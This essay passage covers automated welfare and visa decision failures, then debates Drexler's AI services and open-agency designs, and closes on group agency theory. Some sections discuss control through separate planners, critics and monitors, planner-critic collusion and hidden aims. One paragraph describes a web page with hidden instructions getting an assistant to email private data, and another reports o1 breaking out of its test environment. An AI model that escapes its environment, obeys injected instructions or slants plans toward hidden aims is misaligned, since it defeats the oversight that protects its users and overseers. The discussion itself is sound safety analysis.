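The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations concern the connections between steps. It recommended that lawyers examine the whole exchange of data between the benefits agency and the tax office, and that the benefits agency watch for tribunal decisions that raise wider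 legal questions. It also called for agencies to open their algorithms to independent experts, and for a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' own estimates of their income and hours, and corrects the amount later. Honest parents therefore often have to repay some of it. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded a tougher approach, and the office began to use a self-learning model that scored applications by their risk of being wrong.

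Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reported that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why it had flagged a file. Other parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they would stop the benefits of all its customers, as they did to about 300 families in one 2014 case.

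The next step did the most damage. Officials asked for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. If a signature was missing, or if parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs, the office reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. Suppose a year of childcare cost 10,000 euros and the benefit covered 9,000. A mother who could document only 800 euros of her 1,000-euro share would have to repay the full 9,000. The collection department then refused many parents a normal repayment plan because it had classed them as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

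The model helped to decide which parents officials examined, and people applied the rule that ruined them. Later steps did not correct the result because they used the same rule. When parents appealed, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held until October 2019 that the law required full repayment. Giest and Klievink, in *More than a digital system*, compared the case with an automated system in the United States and found that the organisation's structure and its officials' tasks had changed in both.

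A Dutch parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax office, the judges and parliament itself, which had passed a law with little room for individual circumstances. The data protection authority separately found that the tax office's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

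### Canada's attempt at safer automation

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The algorithm can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one, which avoids one obvious danger of Robodebt. To avoid swaying officers, the department does not show them the sorting rules or the system's analysis of an application. It also chose a decision tree over more complex models because a decision tree is easier to explain.

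In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the official account of this system with applicants' experience. They read the government's impact assessment, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, along with a peer review by the National Research Council. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration. They used software to group the posts into 42 topics, then closely read those in the three topics specific to these visas, about 5% of the collection.

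The assessment put the effect on people's rights and freedoms at "little to no impact". In the posts, people tried to guess what the department wanted. One asked why it had refused a friend for lack of funds when the friend had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover. Others compared experiences as the official waiting time rose from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Das and colleagues conclude that the department's explanations serve auditors much better than applicants.

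Reddit users are not a representative sample, and their posts cannot show what the algorithm did to a particular application. But the study does point to a gap in the approval-only design. If the algorithm wrongly sorts a simple application as complex, the applicant waits longer and has no refusal to appeal.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, released in November 2025. They coded all 409 entries for what each disclosed about data, procedures and human judgement. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Few entries explained how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes. For example, the border agency's name-matching tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, but its entry contains almost nothing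 about how officers review the matches.

The register also omits Chinook, at least under that name. Chinook condenses visa files for officers, and the immigration department says it is a spreadsheet tool, not AI. Das and colleagues studied the register's wording and not the systems themselves, so staff may be trained even where the register doesn't mention training. Still, a list of separate AI tools would be a poor way to find another failure like Robodebt. That failure came from a division by 26, which few people would call AI, and from how later steps used the result.

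### Which step is the decision?

In its SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. That classification matters because Article 22 of the EU's data protection law covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court read the article as a general ban that protects people even if they do not invoke it. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law authorises, but these require safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

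Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning to a public body two weeks later, in December 2023. The Austrian employment service had planned to score jobseekers' prospects and sort them into groups that would receive different help. A lower court had found that this involved no automated decision because counsellors made the final choice. The Supreme Administrative Court held that the score itself could be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and it sent the case back for further fact-finding.

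In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The EU court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the scoring company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to see the material and weigh her interests against the company's.

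Under these rulings, a court can look past the fact that a person makes the final decision and examine how often that person departs from the score. The Dutch risk model would be a borderline case because it determined who faced a check, which could be ruinous, but officials decided what to reclaim. The visa algorithm would be even harder to bring under the rule when it only lengthens a wait. *The Tale of Two Automated States* points out that it is also hard for courts to distinguish a legitimate policy choice from an unreasonable decision once a system has ranked the options at one stage.

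Identifying where a decision was made does not ensure that it is a good one. Australian social security law already let computer programs make decisions and treated these as the department head's own, but Robodebt was still unlawful because an average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

### Many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which was about governments. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem in networks of AI agents. Thompson argued that people should answer for what they personally contributed, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected putting all the blame on whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, or on the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual off.

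Robodebt gave officials and ministers many ways to avoid responsibility. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme while another department was responsible for the law behind it, and ministers could say that nobody had warned them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, because officials could learn of a problem from a draft without having to act on it.

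Investigators eventually assigned some personal blame, in roughly Thompson's way. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses. In 2026 the commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

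In the Netherlands, the blame stayed mostly collective. The whole government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to bring a case against the tax office.

Software increases the number of people who share responsibility for a decision. Raso and Adelmant (2024) examine how data-driven administration disperses decisions and how this affects accountability. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears. They argue that designers and institutions create these by their choices and that AI does not make them inevitable. Their argument is conceptual and they do not test it, but Robodebt fits it well. Its arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to check, but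 it was obscure because people left it out of documents.

### Were the algorithms to blame?

Robodebt's income averaging would have been just as wrong if done by hand, as DHS staff had sometimes done it before 2015, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule did not need a computer. In both countries, politicians wanted savings or a visible fight against fraud, and senior people ignored warnings for years. On this evidence, a bad rule ordered by a minister will lead to bad decisions whether clerks or programs apply it.

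Automation still made the damage much greater. DHS had once followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and in late 2016 the automated scheme was handling roughly that many each week. It could do so only because it left out the slow step of having an officer ask an employer for the facts. That officer might also have noticed that the debts were wrong. Some compliance staff did notice and told their managers, without effect. In the Dutch case, the model, not the harsh rule, directed more of the checks at people without Dutch citizenship.

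Neither case offers much evidence about systems that adapt. Robodebt was a fixed pipeline with no goals of its own. It was the government that wanted to save money, and it kept the scheme going through several versions. Services Australia, as DHS is now called, lists four successive names for the scheme between 2015 and 2019. Robodebt fits the pattern Kenton and colleagues describe, in which a device has no goals by itself but the larger system of device and designers does.

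Officials could also switch Robodebt off at any time. DHS paused it in January 2017, amid widespread complaints in the press, and restarted it after the Ombudsman reported. The department stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts within about two months of the Solicitor-General's advice in 2019. Recipients who knew that the figures were wrong could not stop the scheme themselves, and the officials in charge were slow to find out or preferred not to.

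## Could specialised AI services do the work of one general agent?

Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26, and had no way of detecting that the answer made no sense for somebody who had lost her job halfway through the year. Detecting such errors would take a good deal of general intelligence, which people who thought about advanced AI long expected to find in a single agent. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that a large collection of limited systems could do whatever Good's machine could do, including improve AI.

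### Services that build services

An *AI service* is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request, within a set budget and time. Drexler's main example, translation, shows that a system can know a great deal about the world without having any plans for it. An excellent translation program might have to know a lot about history, law and chemistry, but each job ends when the translation is finished. If developers trained the program for both quality and efficiency, it would use its computation on the text in front of it, not on plans for the future.

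No fixed list of services could cover every task, because new tasks keep turning up. Drexler answers that building a service is also a task, and other services can perform it. Suppose the ministry in the benefit claim wants to check incomes against payslips. It describes the problem to a development service, which requests the payslips' languages and the error rate the ministry can tolerate. The development service trains a payslip reader, tests it on 5,000 old payslips and delivers a version that does not change during use. Six weeks later, a monitoring service finds that the reader confuses gross and net pay on one supermarket's forms. The development service, rather than the reader itself, makes the improvement by training and testing a second version, which the ministry swaps in.

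Drexler called the full arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. "Comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". A collection of services that can always add a missing one can eventually do any task, even if no single system in it can do every task.

Drexler also argued that if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. The work includes inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These jobs depend only loosely on each other, and none requires a system that is good at everything. An advance in one speeds up the others, so progress could become very fast without any agent rewriting itself. Such research could produce a self-rewriting agent, but Drexler saw little reason for anyone to want one.

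The case for specialised services depends largely on separating learning from competence. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and experts intelligent for what they can do. An expert who took a drug that stopped him from forming new memories would still be an expert. Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They collect data from many copies of a system, train a new version in one place and then release it as a fixed product. Drexler gave the example of self-driving cars, which can learn together from millions of miles of driving a day without any car having to learn on the road. A component that doesn't change while it is in use is also easier to test.

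Drexler meant CAIS partly as a description of where AI development was going and partly as advice. He did not promise that it would be safe, since services could empower criminals and help people make dangerous agents and addictive products. He argued that a group of rational agents need not act on one set of goals, but he also thought that systems without goals could drift in harmful directions. He wanted more research on when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

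### Building a factory with an open agency

The 2019 report focuses more on what services could do than on how to organise them for one large job. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) fills that gap by describing an *open agency*, in which different systems propose plans, judge them, carry them out and monitor the results. One of his examples of a suitable task is building a factory. Suppose a government wants a plant that can fill 40 million vaccine doses a year, built within three years for at most 300 million euros.

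1. Officials put the goal, the budget and the deadline into a prompt and send it to several generative models. The models return twenty plans with different sites, equipment and contractors.
2. Other models look for faults. One compares the sites with flood maps, another recalculates the costs and a third checks planning law. They reject fourteen plans, including three whose reasoning nobody can follow.
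3. The officials read the models' comparison of the remaining six and choose one.
4. Separate agents carry out parts of the plan. One has four months to obtain the permits. Another may spend up to 60 million euros on filling machines. Neither can touch the other's budget.
5. Monitoring systems compare the results with the plan. In the fifth month, a survey finds soft clay under the eastern half of the site. The officials stop work there and ask the planning models for alternatives.

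This resembles Simon's account of how the Admiralty designed a battleship, with models in place of the constructors and specialists. Drexler considers this a strength. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his work, he observes that no one understands everything about a spacecraft, yet human institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon.

A single agent running the whole project would have the goal built in, and might resist officials who tried to change it. Its plan might exist only as activity in a neural network. In the open agency, the goal is a prompt, and changing the prompt changes the plans. The planners must write their plans down so that other components can act on them. The purchasing agent's job ends when the machines arrive, so it would gain nothing by taking control of the permits. Drexler also expects plans to include steps for revising them, so changing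 course would be a normal part of the work.

A written plan can still omit the most important fact. If the planning models had information about the clay but left it out, the officials would rely on the second group of models to uncover it. Drexler therefore asks for critics and monitors that are diverse and independent of the planners.

### One model in every role

Drexler wrote that an open agency separates roles, and that a single, highly capable model could in principle fill all of them. The same base model would then perform each role with different instructions, information and permissions. He warned against reading the five steps as five kinds of narrow AI.

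In *Role Architectures*, an essay from March 2023, Drexler argued for dividing the work even if one model could do everything, because division lets people see and correct what is happening and costs very little. A ministry that wants a second human opinion has to pay another expert, whereas a second opinion from a model may need only a new prompt and some computing time. The model could also design the division of labour. Drexler expected the model to do roughly what people want most of the time but occasionally to make serious mistakes, so he wanted to keep the stakes of any single proposal, check or action low.

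Drexler also preferred each task to start from the same fixed model, with no memory of earlier tasks. A critic with no memory of earlier plans cannot learn over time to collude with the planner. A model can still plan far ahead, since it can write a ten-year plan in one short session. But some jobs need memory, such as engineering work that keeps adding to a library of designs. Drexler wanted people to be able to read and audit such stores, and he conceded that this requirement might make the system less capable.

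The main weakness is that the services may not be independent. If the planner and the critic share a base model, both may overlook the clay, just as five copies of one reviewer may overlook the same wrongful refusal. Different training, instructions and information should help. But if changing only the instructions makes little difference, an open agency that runs one model in five roles would get much the same judgement from all five.

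### Splitting up agency, or limiting the parts

Writers influenced by Drexler have divided agency more finely, into goals, awareness of the situation, and the abilities to plan and to act. People already rely on one another for these. When a patient is in a coma, the goal comes from the patient's wishes and the doctor supplies the rest. A client who orders a website has the goal and understands the wider situation, while the designer works out how to handle problems along the way. In the factory example, the government supplies the goal, the survey team supplies awareness, the models plan and the contractors act.

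The four parts together still amount to something like an agent, because the factory project pursues a goal and adapts when the ground turns out to be soft. But its goal is written in a document that officials can read and change, which is much better for control than a goal encoded in a trained network.

It is uncertain whether planning ability can be separated from goals. People can separate them to some extent, as when a homeowner with no wish to steal works out how a burglar would break in. It may be harder to train a strong, general planner without accidentally giving it aims of its own that would slant its plans, and someone at the developer could also insert such aims on purpose.

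In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026), Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose going further than Drexler by limiting what each component can do. They call an agent bounded, relative to a set of goals, if limits on its information, design, resources or available actions stop it from achieving all of them perfectly and without cost. They illustrate this with two chess programs. One looks up positions in a stored table of successful moves and plays better with more memory. The other calculates ahead and plays better with more computing time. A developer who wants to restrain a component therefore has to know which limit will actually restrict it.

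Permissions are the easiest thing to limit. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one assistant access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication all at once. A web page containing hidden instructions could then induce the assistant to email the private data to a stranger, an attack that fails if any one of the three is missing. Abilities are harder to limit because useful and dangerous ones overlap. Much of the knowledge needed to plan a vaccine plant would also help somebody sabotage one. For these cases, Hyland and colleagues suggest separating knowledge from authority, planning from execution and proposal from approval, a division similar to Drexler's roles.

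Hyland and colleagues warn most sharply about the orchestrator, which coordinates the components. If this job requires a general agent with access to all the information and tools, the designers have rebuilt the single agent one level up. The paper suggests giving orchestrators narrow powers to assign work, running several that check one another, publishing their rules for assigning tasks, and passing critical choices to people.

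They acknowledge that a system of bounded parts gets less general ability from the same computing power, that coordination can cancel out the efficiency gained from specialisation, and that a single agent may do better when a task depends on keeping all the context in one place. Their case for safety, made in a position paper, relies on analogies with cells, firms and markets.

### Where the hard part ends up

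Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that dividing a system into services moves the alignment problem without solving it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he predicted that either the services will lack the heart of intelligence and not matter much, or one of them will have it and be as hard to align as any general agent. He made this argument in a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and acknowledged that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

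Suppose that no existing process would let the factory fill 40 million doses within the budget, so a planning model has to invent one. Even if it is called a service, the model will need broad knowledge and the ability to keep pursuing an idea through repeated obstacles. Soares expects such abilities to grow suddenly at some point, and he expects whatever aims the developers trained into the model not to keep up.

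The open agency model contains a partial reply, because it already allows for a very capable planner. The planner has no money and no vote, so if it had a hidden aim, it would have to get a slanted plan past rival planners, critics and officials. This protects people when faults are easier to find than to hide. For example, anyone with a flood map can check whether a proposed site is likely to flood. But a flaw in a new chemical process might appear only after two years of production, and critics able to predict it might need to be nearly as capable as the planner, which would make them just as hard to trust. The reply therefore works for many ordinary projects but gets weaker as plans become more original. Soares complained that Drexler was trying to go around the central problem. Drexler would probably have agreed, since he wrote in *Role Architectures* that "we can solve the problem by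 avoiding it".

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed the 2019 report with Drexler several times before criticising it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gave his own essay as an example of work that can't be divided between services. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. He accepted that a general system might have internal modules, but argued that insisting on modules whose jobs people can specify, or even understand, would make it less competitive than a system that had learned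 its own internal structure. He also noted that people use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so building those abilities once would probably be more efficient than repeating them in every service.

Ngo also worried about the overseer, years before Hyland and colleagues. A service that combines hundreds of others must understand the world broadly and follow its plans for months. If it acquired goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well. In that case, he wrote, the real disagreement is about how well such an overseer could compete.

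Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, made a related prediction in a 2019 summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected services to come first, but a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. His reason was that in vision and language, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had beaten systems that engineers assembled from hand-designed stages. Drexler answered in *Role Architectures* that this lesson applies to how developers build models and has little bearing on how people should use them. One model may be able to do everything, but people would still prompt it differently for different tasks. A general model makes specialised roles easier to set up, because each role no longer needs its own system.

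That answers Shah well, but it leaves part of Ngo's dilemma unresolved. Once every role contains a powerful general model, we can no longer argue that the parts are safe because they are weak. Their safety has to come from their limited permissions and the checks between them.

### Tools, agents and speed

In an older version of this debate, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete such tools in two ways.

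The first is economic. People want directions only because they want to get somewhere. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work, and that delay matters more as the other steps get faster. If officials take two weeks to choose a plan for a three-year project, their decision takes about 1% of the time, and replacing them would save almost nothing. If AI and robots cut the rest of the work to ten weeks, the same two weeks would be a sixth of the total, and someone would propose skipping them. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess tournaments where human players used programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Gwern notes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

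Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard case. It can also always decline to act, so with enough experience to know when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

All this counts heavily against Karnofsky's proposal but less against Drexler's, because many of Drexler's services are agents. The system that buys the filling machines, for example, searches, negotiates and revises its plans. Drexler's proposal requires only that such agents have limited tasks and that people keep the large decisions. He argued that competition puts less pressure on people to hand over these decisions than Gwern supposes. A fighter pilot or a trader has to react at once, but a government choosing a factory has time to compare advice and reason to do so, because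 a mistake would be expensive.

Ngo was less confident. He wrote that a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice has no obvious reason to stay, and that the company might then merge its narrow systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. He reported that Drexler considered this dangerous and more relevant than other threats. The law may keep the chief executive in place, but a chief executive who approves every recommendation will have about as little control as the Dutch clerks who pressed a button to accept the computer's decision on student grants.

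The planning step also carries a danger. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on an AI safety forum, points out that whoever controls a planning tool has one especially powerful resource, the AI itself. The most effective plan for the factory might therefore be to let the planning model run the whole project. An open agency would at least show that plan to critics and officials before anyone acted on it, but they might well approve it if the project were six months late.

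One commenter on Drexler's 2023 essay asked whether an open agency would decide too slowly to stop a hostile agent that someone else had built to plan and act alone. Another replied that AI systems could do most of the checking, in parallel and in real time. This commenter estimated that the checks would take perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware, which a company might accept to avoid a ruinous failure. This proposal addresses speed by taking people out of many decisions, but Drexler had described choosing between plans as a job for people.

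In 2019 Drexler expected very capable services to exist before very capable agents, so that governments could prepare for rivals by using the services to strengthen security. Wei Dai, a computer engineer commenting on Shah's summary, asked why somebody wouldn't assemble the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they could. Shah suggested that an agent would need a conceptual breakthrough, because existing methods produced systems that look ahead only over a limited period. He and Wei Dai eventually agreed that this point was crucial and that Drexler had not established it.

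### The forecasts in late 2026

Much of what Drexler described has happened. Companies use AI models as programmers, reviewers, researchers and managers of other models, often in teams. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that systems with many components now dominate and that orchestration has become central. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler in his newsletter *Import AI 441* with having foreseen before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a crowd of interacting services. AI research has also developed largely as Drexler expected. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, writing code and running experiments for the next version while the current version stays fixed.

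Drexler was wrong about what the services would consist of. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, notes that the report left out foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Readers had pictured a separate model for every job in the economy. The strongest systems of late 2026 are general models, and the same one may both write software and check contracts. Ngo's argument about shared abilities predicted this better than the report did. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. He also accepted that language models had seriously weakened one of his main arguments, that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of narrow ones.

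His claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up worst. Developers compete to sell agents that can work on broad assignments for hours or days. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says this is because customers want them. The page, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Giving o1 a bounded task with a clear end did not keep it within its environment. However, it left to finish the assignment, which is quite different from pursuing a goal of its own for years.

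Drexler sees the new agents as support for his view, describing them as workflows that organise task-focused behaviour. That description fits many of them, which have an assignment and a budget and stop when they finish. But an agent that spends a day on a piece of software usually plans, writes and tests it, and its user may look only at the result. One system then carries out most of the steps of an open agency. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, says that he has left open when people would still want agents. For a wide range of office work, buyers have shown that they want an agent whenever it is quicker and its mistakes do little harm.

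AI services can still build the vaccine factory in five separate steps, and general models make this cheaper than Drexler could have known in 2019. But keeping the steps separate now depends on whoever sets up the system. When each service needed its own narrow model, the planner could not do the purchasing because nobody had trained it to. A general model can do both, and a project manager who is behind schedule can merge the two roles by changing a few lines of instructions and a spending limit.

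## When does a group of systems count as a single agent?

Systems with separate roles can form a single agent without merging into one system. A firm, for example, can act as one agent even when its staff work in different buildings and want different things. Philosophers have worked out what a group needs to be a single agent, and three researchers have recently proposed a way to test whether a group is one.

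### What a group needs in order to be an agent

List's definition of an agent, which requires beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on both, comes from his work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. *Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) applies it to groups. On their functional account, anything that does the job of a belief or a goal counts as one. For example, a firm's belief that demand is falling might consist of a sales report the board has accepted, and its goal might be a profit target in next year's budget.

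List argues that such groups are literally agents. Economists explain prices by treating firms as profit-seekers, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we cannot make sense of a group's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them, just as the success of physics gives us a reason to believe in gravity. The pedestrians on a street fail this test because treating them as one agent doesn't help explain what they do. A group may pass even if its members disagree bitterly about its goals. The argument depends on how good the explanations are, though, and Allison, in his account of the Cuban missile crisis, challenges the explanation that treats each superpower as a single player.

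The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is an agent if we can usefully predict its behavior by treating it as one. List takes successful prediction as good evidence that a system has beliefs and goals, but he thinks whether it has them is a separate fact about the system.

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit considers two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent: how it deals with its physical surroundings and how it deals with others. Both can help show that a person is an agent, but he argues that in practice only dealings with others can establish that a group is one. For example, a housing association might sign a ten-year lease and keep paying the rent after everyone who voted for it has moved away. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of purposes, members who acquiesce, a voice that they authorise, a way of constructing what that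 voice says, and a capacity for commitment. A crowd that runs for the same shelter in a storm lacks an authorised voice and the capacity for commitment.

These criteria suit groups that sign contracts, but they might miss a set of trading programs that together steadily pushed up a price without entering into any agreement. Such a group could matter more to people who have to control AI systems than a housing association does.

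### The discursive dilemma

A group that speaks with one voice has to settle what to say, and voting is the obvious way to do it. Suppose that a benefit requires both residence in the country and a low income, and that three assessors vote on a claim:

| | Is she a resident? | Is her income low? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
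| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each assessor is consistent, the majority views contradict each other. If the office adopted every majority view, it would have to tell the claimant that she meets both conditions and that it is refusing her claim because she does not.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem, the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) compares two ways to resolve it. In the conclusion-driven approach, the office counts only the votes on whether to pay, so it refuses. In the premise-driven approach, it counts the votes on each of the two conditions and applies the law to the results, so it pays.

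The premise-driven approach can produce a result that no member supports. List and Pettit describe a worker-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one. The company buys the guard, although all three would have voted against buying it.

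The dilemma can also build up over months. A political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has ruled out borrowing, its first two decisions may require the cuts, but a majority may still vote against them.

### The impossibility theorem

It might seem that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting three conditions:

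- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of views that the members might hold, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** the rule gives every member's views the same weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

In this theorem, views are rational if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete views include, for each proposition, either it or its negation; consistent views never include both; and deductively closed views include everything under discussion that follows from them. The theorem applies to any group of two or more members who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No rule that meets the theorem's three conditions on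 rules will always give such a group rational views.

The three assessors show why. Exactly two of them support each of the statements "she is a resident", "her income is low" and "she does not meet both conditions". Anonymity means the result cannot depend on which two assessors support a statement, and systematicity means it cannot depend on which statement they support. The rule must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the office contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the office to accept that she meets both conditions, which implies that she is a resident, a statement the office has rejected.

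This argument does not depend on majority voting, so a rule that required two-thirds support, or one that always adopted the minority view, would fail as well. In a group with an even number of members, a tie is enough to create a problem, because a statement and its negation then have equal support.

Goals are no easier to combine than beliefs. Suppose one official would spend a surplus on housing first, then schools, then roads. A second prefers schools, then roads, then housing, and a third prefers roads, then housing, then schools. Majorities prefer housing to schools, schools to roads, and roads to housing, so the group has no favourite. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem, too, extends far beyond majority voting. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two theorems in a follow-up also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and conclude that neither follows straightforwardly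 from the other.

Real groups reach decisions all the same, so they must give something up. List and Pettit describe four workable ways to do this:

| What the group gives up | What it does | Result for the three assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members talk until their views line up along a single scale | The assessor in the middle of the scale prevails |
| Anonymity | One member decides | It depends on who decides |
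| Systematicity | Members vote on the conditions, and the conclusion follows | The office pays |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what every member accepts | The office reaches no decision |

A group could also tolerate contradictions or decline to draw conclusions from what it accepts, but List and Pettit consider neither option feasible.

### A mind of its own

An organisation that contradicted itself would struggle to pursue its purpose. If a benefit office decided that a claimant both did and did not qualify, its staff would not know whether to send the money. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that groups which declare a purpose must make the group's views rational, not only each member's. He calls such groups "social integrates".

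As a result, the group will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, as the office does when it pays the claimant. Anyone who predicted the office's decision by asking the assessors whether they would pay would get it wrong. This is why List and Pettit write that a group agent has to develop "a mind of its own".

They do not mean that the group has a will separate from its members, since under a given procedure the group's views can change only if some member's contribution changes. But the members do not settle the group's views one question at a time. When the office uses the premise-driven approach, the assessors' opinions on residence and income determine whether it pays, and their opinions on whether to pay have no effect.

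A group that doesn't resolve its contradictions looks less like an agent. If the political party goes on promising to cut taxes, spend more on defence and protect all other spending, nobody can work out from those promises what it will do in government. List ascribes goals to the party because they explain its behaviour, and that reason is then much weaker.

It is less clear how much consistency a group needs. The economist Robert Sugden raised the question in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), his critical notice of List and Pettit's book. The firms that Cyert and March described give some reason to answer no. Their departments never settled their differences, yet a rival could still expect such a firm to respond if it lost customers. People also hold inconsistent beliefs and are still agents. Consistency probably comes in degrees, like the capacities that Chai and Railton describe.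 A group may behave like one agent when it sets prices but not when it plans its stock.

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a different puzzle about Pettit's theory, in which a collection of people becomes an agent by committing to reason together. The collection seems to need to be an agent already to make that commitment. The puzzle is easier to solve for software because a designer can impose the arrangement from outside. A ministry could program three AI assessors to vote on the two conditions and apply the law to the result, without the assessors having to commit to anything.

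### Do group agents really exist?

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that List and Pettit have given no good reason to believe in group agents. Spiegel prefers the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how early humans came to hunt together. In this account, each hunter had a role and knew that the others shared the aim of catching a particular antelope. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys also coordinate their movements, but each tries to keep the prey for itself. Spiegel takes the human hunt to involve only individuals who have aligned their intentions, and treats "Russia" and "Facebook" as convenient names for large numbers of such individuals.

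Spiegel accepts that talking about group agents can be simpler than describing their members. But the laws of thermodynamics are also simpler than a description of every particle in a gas, and physicists can derive them from the behaviour of particles. Spiegel thinks the impossibility theorem shows only that one way of combining views has failed. The members can relax a condition and accept the result without anyone having to suppose that a new mind has appeared.

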